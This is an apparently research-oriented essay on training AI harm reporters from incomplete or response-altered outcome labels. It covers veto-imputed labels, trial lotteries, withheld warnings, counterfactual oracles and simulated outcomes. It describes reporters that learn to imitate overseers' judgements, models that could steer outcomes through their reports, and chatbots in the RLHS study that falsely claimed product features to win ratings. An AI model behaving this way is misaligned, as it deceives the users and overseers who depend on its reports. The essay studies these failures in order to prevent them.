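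For the self-fulfilling warning with an observed risk of 0.10 + 0.5r, the range runs from the baseline of 10% to the stable value of 20%. For the self-defeating warning with an observed risk of 0.25 − 0.5r, it runs from 12.5% to 25%. Both results assume that the response to a range falls between the weakest and strongest responses that single numbers inside it would provoke. Overseers learn more from a range than from the single honest report, because the range includes the baseline risk. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could refer a case to people when the range includes the guardrail's limit, as the second range would if the limit were 20%.

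The method needs an estimate of what would happen after every possible report, but only the report that the overseers receive gets an outcome label. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate what would happen after the others. Fixing the rule in advance removes the predictor's discretion, but errors in those estimates can still shift the range.

A predictor with no incentive to steer outcomes can still be part of a system that has one. Bengio and colleagues note that a scaffold combining their Predictor with an untrusted agent may itself be agentic, and their proof does not cover the safety of such systems. If the lab trains the planner by reinforcement learning on what happens after each report, the planner can learn which plans get reports that lead overseers to increase its reward through their responses. The reporter would then influence outcomes in a direction the planner's training favours,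 though its own training never rewarded this.

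## Do these biases favour reporters that imitate human judgement?

Missing and altered outcomes push a reporter towards imitating its overseers only in some conditions. Training on the outcomes of executed plans penalises imitation, because those outcomes include harms that the overseers didn't foresee. Vetoed plans have no outcomes, so training on outcomes alone neither rewards nor penalises imitation there. Training does reward imitation when a lab labels the vetoed plans with the overseers' own verdicts. The incentives change again when people act on the reporter's warnings.

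### Plans that ran

The thousand-plan example shows how large these effects can be. The comparison uses squared error added up over all labelled plans, because log loss would be infinite for a reporter that gave a plan a 0% risk and was wrong once. For n plans with harm rate p and report r, the expected total is

n[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

The direct translator reports 1.25% for the 640 sound plans that ran and 25% for the 160 flawed ones, for a total score of 7.9 + 30 = 37.9. A human simulator that reports only the harms the overseers foresaw would report 0% for all 800 plans, because the overseers expected no harm from any plan they ran. Each of the 48 harms then adds one point, for a total of 48. A human simulator that imitates better-informed overseers would report the average harm rate of 6% for every executed plan and score 45.1, which is still worse than the direct translator.

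Almost all of this difference comes from the flawed plans. If 16 executed plans had the hidden flaw instead of 160, the direct translator's advantage over the 0% reports would shrink from about 10 points to about 1. Outcome labels therefore discourage imitation only to the extent that the overseers have approved plans they misjudged.

### Plans that nobody ran

The 200 vetoed plans don't affect a reporter's error, so very different reporters can share the lowest score of 37.9. These include the direct translator and a *hybrid* that reports the true risk of executed plans but a 100% risk for any plan the overseers would veto. The small reporter with c = 0, which ignores the warning sign, also scores 37.9.

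That last reporter assigns a 1.25% probability of harm to plans that the overseers thought too dangerous to run, which is the opposite of imitating them. Missing labels therefore don't by themselves favour reporters that imitate human judgement. Other features of training, such as a preference for small parameters, determine which reporter is learned.

Those features might sometimes favour imitation. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, and a reporter that shares the predictor's computation could reuse that model. An agent whose plans are reviewed has a particular reason to predict vetoes, because a vetoed plan never has its intended effects. But a hybrid still needs an extra rule that doesn't reduce its loss on outcome labels. If training is biased towards simple reporters, that rule makes the hybrid a less likely result.

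### Treating a veto as proof of harm

A lab may not want to leave a fifth of its plans unlabelled. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) propose using the experts' decisions as labels wherever the experts are consistent. They train a model to predict those decisions, which are on record for every case. If the predicted chance of the decision that would have revealed a case's outcome is below 5%, they treat the experts' prediction as the outcome. Other cases keep their real outcomes, if they have any, and the researchers can reweight them to correct for the remaining selection.

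They tested this on child-maltreatment hotline records from Allegheny County, using only the first referral for each child. They labelled a call "no placement" if workers would almost certainly screen it out. This made little difference to measured performance on the real records, because the model was rarely confident enough that workers would screen out a call. It helped much more on an artificial version of the data, in which they had made the workers' confident decisions correct by construction. This shows that the method can pass on expert knowledge when it exists, but not how often experts have it.

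The method assumes that consistent experts are usually right. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this reasonable for knowledgeable experts in many settings, and leave shared misconceptions to future work. The assumption is much stronger for vetoes than for screened-out calls, because a veto shows that the overseers found the risk unacceptable, which can happen well below a risk of 50%. If workers consistently screen out families with a 2% chance of a placement, the label "no placement" is right 98 times in 100. If overseers consistently veto plans with a 36% risk of harm, their decisions may also be sensible, but the label "harm" is wrong 64 times in 100.

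In the example, every plan with a warning sign gets a veto, so the lab would label all 200 as harmful. Only 72 of them would have caused harm if run, so 128 of these imputed labels would be false. The table shows the effect on four reporters. The last column gives the error each reporter would have if the lab could see the real outcome of every plan.

| Reporter | Error on executed plans | Error on vetoed plans labelled "harm" | Total on training labels | Total on real outcomes of all 1,000 plans |
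|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 37.9 | 84.8 | 122.7 | 81.1 |
| Human simulator reporting verdicts (0% or 100%) | 48 | 0 | 48 | 176 |
| Human simulator reporting averages (6% or 36%) | 45.1 | 81.9 | 127.0 | 91.2 |
| Hybrid | 37.9 | 0 | 37.9 | 165.9 |

The imputed labels reverse the ranking of the direct translator and the human simulator that reports verdicts. The direct translator loses 84.8 points for giving risks of 30% and 60% to plans the lab labelled as certain harms. The human simulator that reports averages does even worse. Veto labels therefore reward copying the overseers' decisions rather than their estimates of risk.

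The hybrid does best, and training could easily find it. The small reporter becomes a hybrid if c, its parameter for the warning sign, grows very large. Using vetoes as labels now increases c, whereas outcome labels alone had no effect on it.

With a limit of 20%, the hybrid makes the same decisions as the direct translator in this example. Both block the flawed plans and the plans with a warning sign, so 640 plans run and 8 cause harm. A pure human simulator would be much more dangerous because it would let the flawed plans through. The hybrid fails when the overseers veto something safe. If plans with only the warning sign had a true risk of 2%, a direct translator would give 2%, but the hybrid would still give 100% and appear to confirm the overseers' mistake.

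De-Arteaga and colleagues see an advantage in a tool that agrees with people's confident judgements, because people may distrust one that contradicts them. But when the lab has trained a harm reporter to agree with the overseers, they might mistake that agreement for independent support for their vetoes.

Their method neither solves nor worsens the problem of information missing from the record. In the failed-backup example, the overseers ran half of the plans that had the same recorded features. That is far above 5%, so the method imputes no labels, and the model still learns a risk of 10% where the true average is 30%.

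*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the method, which tries to establish whether experts agree when each case has only one reviewer. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each expert's past decisions affect a model's prediction. The researchers infer that experts agree when the model confidently predicts a decision and the prediction rests on many experts' records rather than one or two.

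The 2021 method also uses experts' decisions to make up for an incomplete outcome measure, since an out-of-home placement captures only part of what call workers mean by risk. The model learns from experts where they seem consistent and from observed outcomes elsewhere. It was more precise on cases whose risk the placement outcome had missed. But if a lab followed the same rule for both approvals and vetoes, it would label all 800 executed plans harmless, because the overseers consistently ran them. The 48 recorded harms would disappear from the training data, and the human simulator that reports verdicts would fit the labels perfectly. This discussion assumes that outcomes are correct and measure the right thing, so there is no reason here to let a verdict override them.

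The researchers acknowledge that consistency may come from shared errors or biases, and that observed data alone can't show whether it does. Adding overseers who follow the same rule would make the vetoes look better supported without making any imputed label more accurate.

### Asking experts what would have happened

A lab could ask for a probability directly instead of treating a veto as a probability of 100%. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Doctors often withdraw life support when they think recovery is unlikely, and the patient's death then doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

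Of 2,497 patients, 1,068 had usable outcomes ("certain" cases) and 1,429 did not ("uncertain" cases). In 867 of the uncertain cases, the patient died after life support was withdrawn. In the other 562, organ failure or another cardiac arrest prevented doctors from observing whether the brain would recover. For each uncertain case, three to five experts read a summary and estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to leave hospital if treatment had continued. They chose from seven ranges, from no chance to more than 50%, and the researchers averaged their answers as probabilities.

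Shen and colleagues keep these estimates apart from real outcomes in both training and testing. The training loss is

L = L_certain + λ L_align,

where L_certain measures errors on observed outcomes, L_align is the average squared distance from the experts' estimates on uncertain cases, and λ sets how much those estimates count. In testing, they compare predictions for certain cases with outcomes and predictions for uncertain cases with the experts' estimates, and never merge the two scores. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error on certain cases.

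| Model | AUC on certain cases | Brier score on certain cases | Average distance from experts on uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, certain cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Decision trees, uncertain cases labelled "no recovery" | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
| Decision trees, experts' average estimates as labels | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, certain cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
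| Neural network, moderate alignment | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong alignment | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUC hardly changes, so a lab that checked only how models rank patients with known outcomes would miss the differences. The strongly aligned network's predictions are close to the experts' but very inaccurate for these patients. Predicting the group's 68% recovery rate for every one of them would have given a Brier score of about 0.22, roughly half the network's. Part of the inaccuracy comes from a separate setting that gave extra weight to patients with poor outcomes in both aligned networks.

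The second row is the medical equivalent of treating every veto as proof of harm. Its model agrees more closely with the experts than a model trained on their actual estimates. Most of those estimates were very low, so a model can score well on agreement by being pessimistic about everyone. In 686 of the 1,429 uncertain cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or less and at least one put it higher, a disagreement that could affect treatment. Shen and colleagues warn that models trained on the "no recovery" label largely learn to predict when doctors used to limit treatment, which would make them a medical form of the human simulator.

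In the thousand-plan example, using good risk estimates as labels would do much less harm than using vetoes. Suppose the overseers correctly estimate that the vetoed plans have an average risk of 36%, and the lab labels each of those plans with that number. The direct translator's total error is then 40.8, lower than the 45.1 of the human simulator that reports averages. A hybrid that repeats the 36% still does slightly better, at 37.9. If the overseers' estimate were 80%, the direct translator's error would rise to 79.5, while that of a human simulator that repeated the 80% would stay at 45.1. The human simulator does better than the direct translator once the estimate passes about 51%.

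The hybrid in the example loses no accuracy on executed plans, whereas the aligned models in the cardiac study lost accuracy on the certain cases. This is probably because the warning sign perfectly separates vetoed plans from executed ones, while certain and uncertain patients often look alike in the features Shen and colleagues used. A large reporter reading a detailed latent state could probably separate the two groups well. It might then copy the overseers on vetoed plans without losing accuracy on executed ones, and a lab that scored the two groups separately would see no trade-off to warn it.

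### Label errors and the human simulator

As Christiano and colleagues argue for the SmartVault, a human simulator gains an advantage by copying systematic errors in the labels. Random variation in outcomes doesn't give it this advantage. Three in four of the executed plans with only the hidden flaw finish safely, but the best report for each of them is still a 25% chance of harm. Veto labels, however, are wrong in a predictable way, so a reporter can lower its loss by predicting the error.

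Christiano and colleagues nevertheless regarded data errors as a lesser obstacle. If training favoured the direct translator with perfect labels, it would still do so with a small enough share of errors. They suggested that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. In the thousand-plan example, 12.8% of all labels are false, more than a thousand times that rate.

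Their remedies work better for rare labelling mistakes than for the many false labels that vetoes produce. One is to penalise an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, and to train an AI critic to point out how they might be wrong. Careful overseers would then decline to say that most vetoed plans would have caused harm, which would again leave the lab without labels for those plans. Another remedy is to use influence functions to find the few examples that push training towards the human simulator, then relabel or discard them. The 2021 child-welfare method uses influence functions for almost the opposite purpose, to find expert decisions worth trusting as labels. This second remedy works poorly when false labels outnumber true ones, as they do among the vetoed plans.

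Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of the argument. In their model, an agent answers questions and an evaluator scores each answer by whether it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An answer is honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the training data contain learnable mistakes, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest and simulates the evaluator, because getting the highest score requires giving the evaluator's likely verdict even when something else is more likely to be true.

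Vetoes used as labels appear to fit this definition. For the 160 plans with only the warning sign, the most probable truth is "no harm", at 70%, but the label is always "harm". An optimal agent would therefore answer "harm" for all of them. (The proof relies on a lemma about questions that the agent's information fully settles, which isn't the case here. The reasoning should still apply if the agent's world model is accurate enough to tell which answer is more likely.)

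Under Theorem 5.2, discussed earlier, even perfect feedback may produce a simulator if the training method treats all equally capable agents alike. Friedl and colleagues don't discuss labels that are missing because of a veto, so applying the theorem to a reporter trained only on executed plans is an inference. An evaluator could use the recorded outcome if a plan ran and the overseers' verdict if it didn't. It would always be right about executed plans and often wrong about vetoed ones. The hybrid is the reporter that simulates this evaluator, and the outcome labels don't rule it out. But the same reasoning allows many other reporters, including the one with c = 0, and real training methods are more likely to produce some reporters than others.

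The theorems have other limits. They concern single best guesses instead of probabilities, so a risk of 1.25% and a risk of 25% both lead to the answer "no harm", and the hidden flaw doesn't change that answer. The model also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Theorem 5.1 requires that the agent's answer does not affect anything that helps determine its score, a condition that fails when people act on warnings.

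### When people act on warnings

Once overseers respond to a reporter, even correctly recorded outcomes of executed plans can favour a reporter that misses the flaw. In the earlier example, overseers responded to warnings about the flawed plans by adding safeguards, which cut those plans' risk of harm from 25% to 5% and total harms from 48 to 16. The table compares reporters on outcomes from before and after the safeguards were added.

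| Reporter | Report for flawed plans | Error if nobody acts | Error after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator reporting baseline risk | 25% | 37.9 | 21.9 |
| Reporter of observed risk | 5% | 44.3 | 15.5 |
| Human simulator reporting no harm | 0% | 48 | 16 |

The direct translator goes from best to worst because overseers responded to its warnings by adding safeguards, which prevented 48 harms. If the lab replaced it with the human simulator, which almost matches the best score on these records, the overseers would stop adding safeguards and those harms would return.

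The best-fitting reporter in the last column gives the observed risk, so it must predict how the overseers react. It needs a model of their behaviour for this, but it doesn't have to repeat their beliefs. Suppose the overseers believe only half of the warnings about the flawed plans, perhaps because only those warnings mention something they can check. They add safeguards to these 80 plans, which cuts the risk to 5%, and run the other 80 unchanged, with a risk of 25%.

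A reporter that models the overseers' reactions gives a 5% chance of harm to the plans they worry about and 25% to the plans they consider safe. A reporter that repeats the overseers' beliefs does roughly the opposite, giving 25% to the plans whose warnings they believed and their usual 6% to the rest. On the outcomes of these 160 plans, modelling the reactions gives a total squared error of 18.8, compared with 22.0 for reporting the baseline risk and 24.9 for repeating the beliefs. Here, the altered outcomes favour a reporter that understands the overseers in detail, while one that agrees with them scores worse than the baseline.

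A reporter that predicts how overseers will react may still be a direct translator, but one that answers a different question. If the world model represents what the overseers will do, the reporter can truthfully state the risk given their response. However, learning to predict reactions might make training more likely to produce a human simulator, because the reporter would already have learned much of what it needs to simulate people. None of these papers tests whether this happens.

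### Could the reporter extrapolate correctly?

A reporter might get the vetoed plans right without any labels for them. The world model computes a latent state for every candidate plan, including the vetoed ones. If the latent state represents a predicted loss of data in much the same way whatever the cause, a reporter that has learned to recognise the loss in executed plans could also recognise it in vetoed ones. Christiano and colleagues hoped for something similar from their original training method, because translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer questions.

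A small change to the example shows when this would work. Suppose the latent state contains a number q, the world model's own estimate of the risk, and the reporter computes

log(r / (1 − r)) = a + b log(q / (1 − q)).

If q is accurate, the executed plans have q = 1.25% and q = 25%. Matching their harm rates requires a = 0 and b = 1. The reporter then correctly predicts 30% and 60% for the two kinds of vetoed plan. The reporter no longer has to learn a separate effect for the warning sign, because q already includes it.

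This depends on the world model being as reliable for vetoed plans as for executed ones. If it assigned q = 5% to plans with only the warning sign when their true risk is 30%, the reporter would repeat the error, and no recorded outcome would contradict it. Results from other fields are mixed. In the bail data, a model trained on defendants whom lenient judges released predicted outcomes well for those whom stricter judges released. The electrocardiogram models ranked untested patients worse than chance.

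A lab could look for evidence of imitation without running vetoed plans. It could leave one kind of executed plan out of training, such as every plan that touches backups, and test whether the reporter still predicts the outcomes. This test would be most informative for kinds of plan that the overseers misjudged, because a reporter that imitates human judgement on unfamiliar plans would repeat their mistakes.

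Vetoes unrelated to danger offer another test. Suppose the overseers also reject some plans for being too expensive, and cheaper versions of the same plans have run safely. A reporter that copies vetoes would predict a high risk of harm for the expensive versions, while a direct translator would predict a similar, low risk for both versions.

Neither test can settle the question for plans with the warning sign. A reporter could pass both tests and still be wrong about these plans if they cause harm in a way that no executed plan does.

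## What can trial runs, withheld warnings and simulated outcomes add?

Running some of the vetoed plans is the surest way to find out what they would do. A lab can also withhold some of the reporter's warnings to see what happens when nobody acts on them, or have the agent's world model simulate the missing outcomes. Trial runs and withheld warnings produce labels from real outcomes but cause some extra harm. Simulation avoids that harm, but its labels are only as accurate as the world model.

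### A lottery for vetoed plans

Suppose each of the 200 plans with a warning sign has a 5% chance of running despite the veto. On average, ten run and 3.6 of them cause harm. Inverse-probability weighting counts each outcome 1/0.05 = 20 times, which turns 3.6 harms into 72, the true number.

One lottery of this size gives only a rough estimate. The standard error of a harm rate p measured in n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 15 percentage points for a rate of 36% and ten runs. A lab that saw four harms in ten runs would estimate a rate of 40%, but a true rate of 20% would still produce four or more harms 12% of the time. At a rate of 36%, cutting the standard error to 5 points would take about 92 runs, of which about 33 would cause harm.

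Ten runs can still show that a reporter is badly wrong. The reporter with c = 0, which ignores the warning sign, predicts 0.6 harms among the ten plans. If it were right, three or more harms would occur less than 1% of the time. Under the true risks, three or more occur 77% of the time. The lottery causes 3.6 harms on average, and only once, whereas putting that reporter in charge added 8 harms for every thousand plans.

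A lottery also works when the overseers know something that isn't in the record, because the draw doesn't depend on what they know. The plans it picks are therefore representative of all the vetoed ones. In the failed-backup example, the 80 plans that ran caused 8 harms, and reweighting them gave a risk of 10%. If the lab also runs a random 5% of the 80 vetoed plans, that adds four runs and two harms. Each of those harms counts 20 times, since only one in 20 vetoed plans was run, so the two count as 40. The total is 48 harms in 160 plans, or 30%, which is the true rate.

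This advantage disappears if overseers can remove the plans that worry them most from the draw. Hudson also doubts random choice because people may not know the exact probabilities they give each action. Using a random number generator solves that problem, but it doesn't make people willing to run a plan that looks disastrous.

### When the harm is rare

To be 95% confident that a kind of plan causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, a lab needs about 30,000 runs with no harm. If the risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of that many harmless runs in a row would be (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If one run causes harm, the lab needs about 47,000 runs in total.

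Even if a kind of plan carries half the allowed risk, at 1 in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without harm. At ten trial runs per thousand proposals, the lab would also need three million proposals to reach 30,000 runs, and the agent would probably have changed long before then.

### Smaller and reversible trials

A lab can limit the damage by running a plan on a copy of the data, on a few machines, or in a system it can restore afterwards. The label then records the outcome of the trial, and the full plan may carry a different risk.

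Suppose the 30% risk of a plan with only the warning sign consists of a 20% chance of damaging the database and a 10% chance of damaging outside systems that depend on it. A copy has no connection to those outside systems, so trials on it show a risk of 20%, however many the lab runs. Small trials can also miss harms that depend on scale, since a plan may work on ten machines but overload a shared server when it runs on a thousand. Restoring the system doesn't help with harm that appears months later, or with a confidential message that has already been sent. The lab could block outgoing messages during the trial, but that would leave that part of the plan untested.

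If a small trial damages a realistic copy, that is good evidence that the plan is dangerous, but a trial that does no damage is weaker evidence that the plan is safe. Small trials are therefore more useful for confirming a veto than for overturning one.

### Scoring only the reports that nobody reads

A trial run can measure the baseline risk only if the lab keeps the warning from overseers who would respond by adding a safeguard. In the earlier example, overseers respond to warnings about the 160 flawed plans with a safeguard that cuts the risk of harm from 25% to 5%. If the lab withholds 16 of those warnings at random, those 16 plans cause 4 harms on average, 3.2 more than the 0.8 expected with the safeguard. The lab can use the results to estimate the 25% baseline, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

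Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, made this idea the basis of a design for an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random "erasure" occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read what it wrote. The reward is

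R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is E[F | erasure], the expected outcome when nobody reads the answer.

Withholding the report also removes the incentive to steer the outcome. A report that nobody reads can't change the probability of harm, so honest reporting is again the best policy. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a diagram of two parallel worlds. The oracle's reward depends only on the world where nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing the other world.

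Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies, which earned whole-number profits from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from the hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts didn't, because publication raised profits. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A harm reporter trained this way would likewise report a 25% chance of harm for the flawed plans, although harm followed only 5% of its published warnings.

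Even when a report is hidden, someone else's warning can still affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that nobody should put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If a second reporter caught half of the 16 flawed plans and the overseers protected those eight, the 16 plans would cause 2.4 harms on average, and the lab would estimate the baseline risk at 15%.

### Which outcomes are still missing?

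Hiding a report doesn't produce outcomes for the 200 vetoed plans, because the overseers can see the warning sign on those plans without the report and would still veto them on their own judgement. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. For a vetoed plan, that test would be a trial run.

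Hiding some reports can supply missing outcomes when the reporter itself blocks plans. Suppose it normally blocks all 160 flawed plans. If the lab hides 16 of those reports, the plans go to the overseers, who see nothing wrong and run them. Hiding the reports adds 4 harms instead of 3.2, because the blocked plans would have caused none. But the lab can discover false alarms that would otherwise have stayed uncorrected.

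The planner also discards many candidates before anyone reviews them. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a related problem, in which an oracle recommends one research project from a list and the funder has nothing to compare it with. They suggest also funding a second project chosen at random. A lab could similarly run a random candidate from the planner's list occasionally, although most of these would probably be useless and reveal little about danger.

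### Are unread cases like the ones that matter?

The lab may refuse to hide warnings about its most important plans. Suppose half of the flawed plans involve customer data and have a baseline risk of 40%, while the other half have a baseline risk of 10%. If the lab hides warnings only about plans without customer data, it will measure a risk of 10%, although the average across all flawed plans is 25%. This violates positivity again, because some plans never run without a warning.

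Overseers may also behave differently when a report is missing. If they take its absence as reassurance, they may check less carefully than they did before the lab had a reporter, and the measured risk will overestimate the earlier risk. A missing report therefore has to look different from a report of low risk.

Overseers can also learn from the warnings they do see. After enough warnings about old backups, they might start checking backups on every plan, and the cases where they saw no warning would then show a risk nearer 5% than 25%. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) suggest having some staff handle only the cases without scores. This works only if what those staff learned earlier doesn't last. If it does, the researchers regard the lower risk as a real change that the next score should reflect.

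### How many warnings to hide

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call the cases without scores a *holdout set* and ask how large it should be. If n of N cases go without a score, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost of a case without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost of a case whose score was fitted to n held-out cases. A larger holdout set makes the score more accurate but leaves more cases without one.

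Suppose we count the extra harms from the flawed plans, meaning those that perfect warnings would have prevented, so k₁ = 0.2. Suppose also that k₂(n) = 0.2/n, so a reporter trained on a single held-out plan is no better than none. The number of extra harms is then lowest when n is about √N. That means hiding 13 of 160 warnings (8%), but only 40 of 1,600 (2.5%).

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove a related result for scores that need updating because the true risk drifts over time. If the loss from an inaccurate score is proportional to its squared error, a holdout set can limit the growth in total loss to N^(2/3), provided updates become more frequent as N grows. With naïve updating, total loss grows at least in proportion to N. If N rises a thousandfold, total loss therefore rises about a hundredfold with the holdout set and at least a thousandfold with naïve updating.

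They illustrate the method with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. Patients in the holdout set would get no score, and their doctors would follow ordinary best practice. If it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, k₁ is infinite and the method can't be used.

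### Medical trials that hid predictions

Doctors have run trials much like this. *PRERISK Study* (Kluivers, Neuman and colleagues, 2025) tested a different pre-eclampsia score at five Dutch hospitals. For 442 women, doctors saw the score each week and were supposed to admit anyone with a predicted risk of 5% or more. For another 435, the score stayed hidden from patients, doctors and researchers until the analysis.

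The researchers used only the women with hidden scores to measure how well the score predicted complications, because nobody had acted on those predictions. These women still received routine care, so the trial measured their risk under that care. Similarly, hiding a harm report lets researchers measure the risk with the overseers' usual precautions in place.

The trial also tested whether showing the score helped. Complications affected 41.6% of the women whose doctors saw it and 39.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing the score didn't reduce time in hospital either, and Kluivers and colleagues recommend against its routine use. Doctors often departed from the protocol, and sent 83 women home despite scores of 5% or more. A lab could make the same comparison by hiding some of its reporter's warnings, to find out whether the ones it showed were preventing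 harm.

Withholding a useful warning can lead to avoidable deaths. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which a model used ECGs to warn doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group whose doctors received the model's reports, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the death rate was about 31% lower with the warnings.

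Hiding warnings is reasonable before a trial like this because nobody knows whether they help. It is much harder to justify afterwards, even though later versions of the model will also need cases where the warning was hidden. A lab therefore has good reason to collect such cases early.

A milder option is to make some warnings less prominent. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. When the estimate was 2% or more, the system randomly used either an alert that interrupted the doctor or one that didn't.

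A lab could use the same design to estimate baseline risk, which is the risk of harm when a flawed plan gets no protection. Suppose overseers protect every flawed plan after a prominent warning and half of them after a quiet one, and the observed risks are 5% and 15%. Protecting the extra 50% of plans lowers the risk by 10 points, so protecting all of them lowers it by 20, from a baseline of 25%. Making sixteen warnings quiet would lead to 1.6 extra harms on average, compared with 3.2 if the lab withheld them. However, the calculation assumes that the safeguard works equally well on plans that get it only after a prominent warning and on plans that get it after either kind.

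### Simulating what would have happened

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a counterfactual oracle that withholds warnings only inside the model it uses for planning. People can read every real warning, and the paper points out that a warning about a risk ought to help prevent the harm it predicts. But nobody observes what happens without a warning, so the accuracy of the oracle's answer depends on its model.

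In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested simulated outcomes as training feedback for chatbots. Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards answers that people rate highly. If people rate advice before they know how it turned out, a chatbot can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic. In *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation*, a simulated user acts on the advice, a world model simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing that result.

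The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, a user needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had access to every product's features, but the user had to ask about them. Utility was −1 if the user bought a product without the required feature and 0 if the user bought nothing. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, an open language model. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the evaluator and, in the second row, also as the world model.

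| Feedback used in training | Average user rating (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training with simulated outcomes largely corrected this, even when the chatbot's own, less accurate model generated them. In a study of 200 people using chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, average utility was 0.43 and 23% of users regretted their decision with simulated outcomes, compared with −0.16 and 64% with immediate ratings. Users' ratings before they learned the outcome were almost identical, at 3.69 and 3.74 out of 5.

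Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model don't give the chatbot a reason to mislead users, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. The same argument applies to a harm reporter whose labels come from simulations that ignore its reports, though those labels can still be wrong.

The missing outcomes also affect the world model, because its training data includes no runs of plans with only the warning sign. If it puts the risk of these plans at 5% instead of 30%, simulating all 160 gives about 8 harms instead of 48, and more simulations only bring the reporter's estimate closer to 5%. The world model may also simulate flawed plans without a safeguard inaccurately if every flawed plan in its training data had one.

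Someone or something must also decide whether a simulated future contains harm. In the shopping task, this seems to have required little more than checking a purchase against a list of features. In the SmartVault, people who watch a simulated video will label a convincing fake diamond as safe, which again favours the human simulator. Labelling harm from the latent state instead would require the ability that the reporter is supposed to learn. A conventional simulator can avoid this problem because its program records where every object is, but it covers only the harms that its designers thought to include.

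### Choosing and combining methods

| Method | Missing outcomes | Altered outcomes | Cost in the example | Where it can't be used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial runs | Supplies them for every plan in the lottery | Removes the effect only if nobody acts on a warning | 3.6 harms for 10 runs | Plans that might cause irreversible harm |
| Withheld warnings | Supplies them only for plans that the reporter blocks and the overseers would run | Removes the effect of the hidden reports | 3.2 extra harms for 16 hidden warnings | Plans that the overseers veto anyway, or that nobody may run without a warning |
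| Simulated outcomes | Fills them in with the world model's predictions | Removes the effect only if the world model can predict what happens without a response | Computing time | Harms that the world model gets wrong or that nobody can recognise in its predictions |

Where none of these is acceptable, the lab has to fall back on worst-case bounds such as those that Valdrighi and colleagues use.

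A lab can also use trial runs to correct a simulation. It could simulate all 200 vetoed plans, run ten at random, and adjust the simulated harm rate by the average difference between the real and simulated results for those ten. This corrects the bias on average, even if the world model is badly wrong, but it hardly reduces the number of real runs needed. Even if the world model gave exactly the right risks of 30% and 60%, adding the simulation would lower the standard error only from 15.2 to 14.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from chance, because a plan with a 30% risk may or may not end in harm. Simulation would save many runs only if it could predict which individual plans would end in harm.
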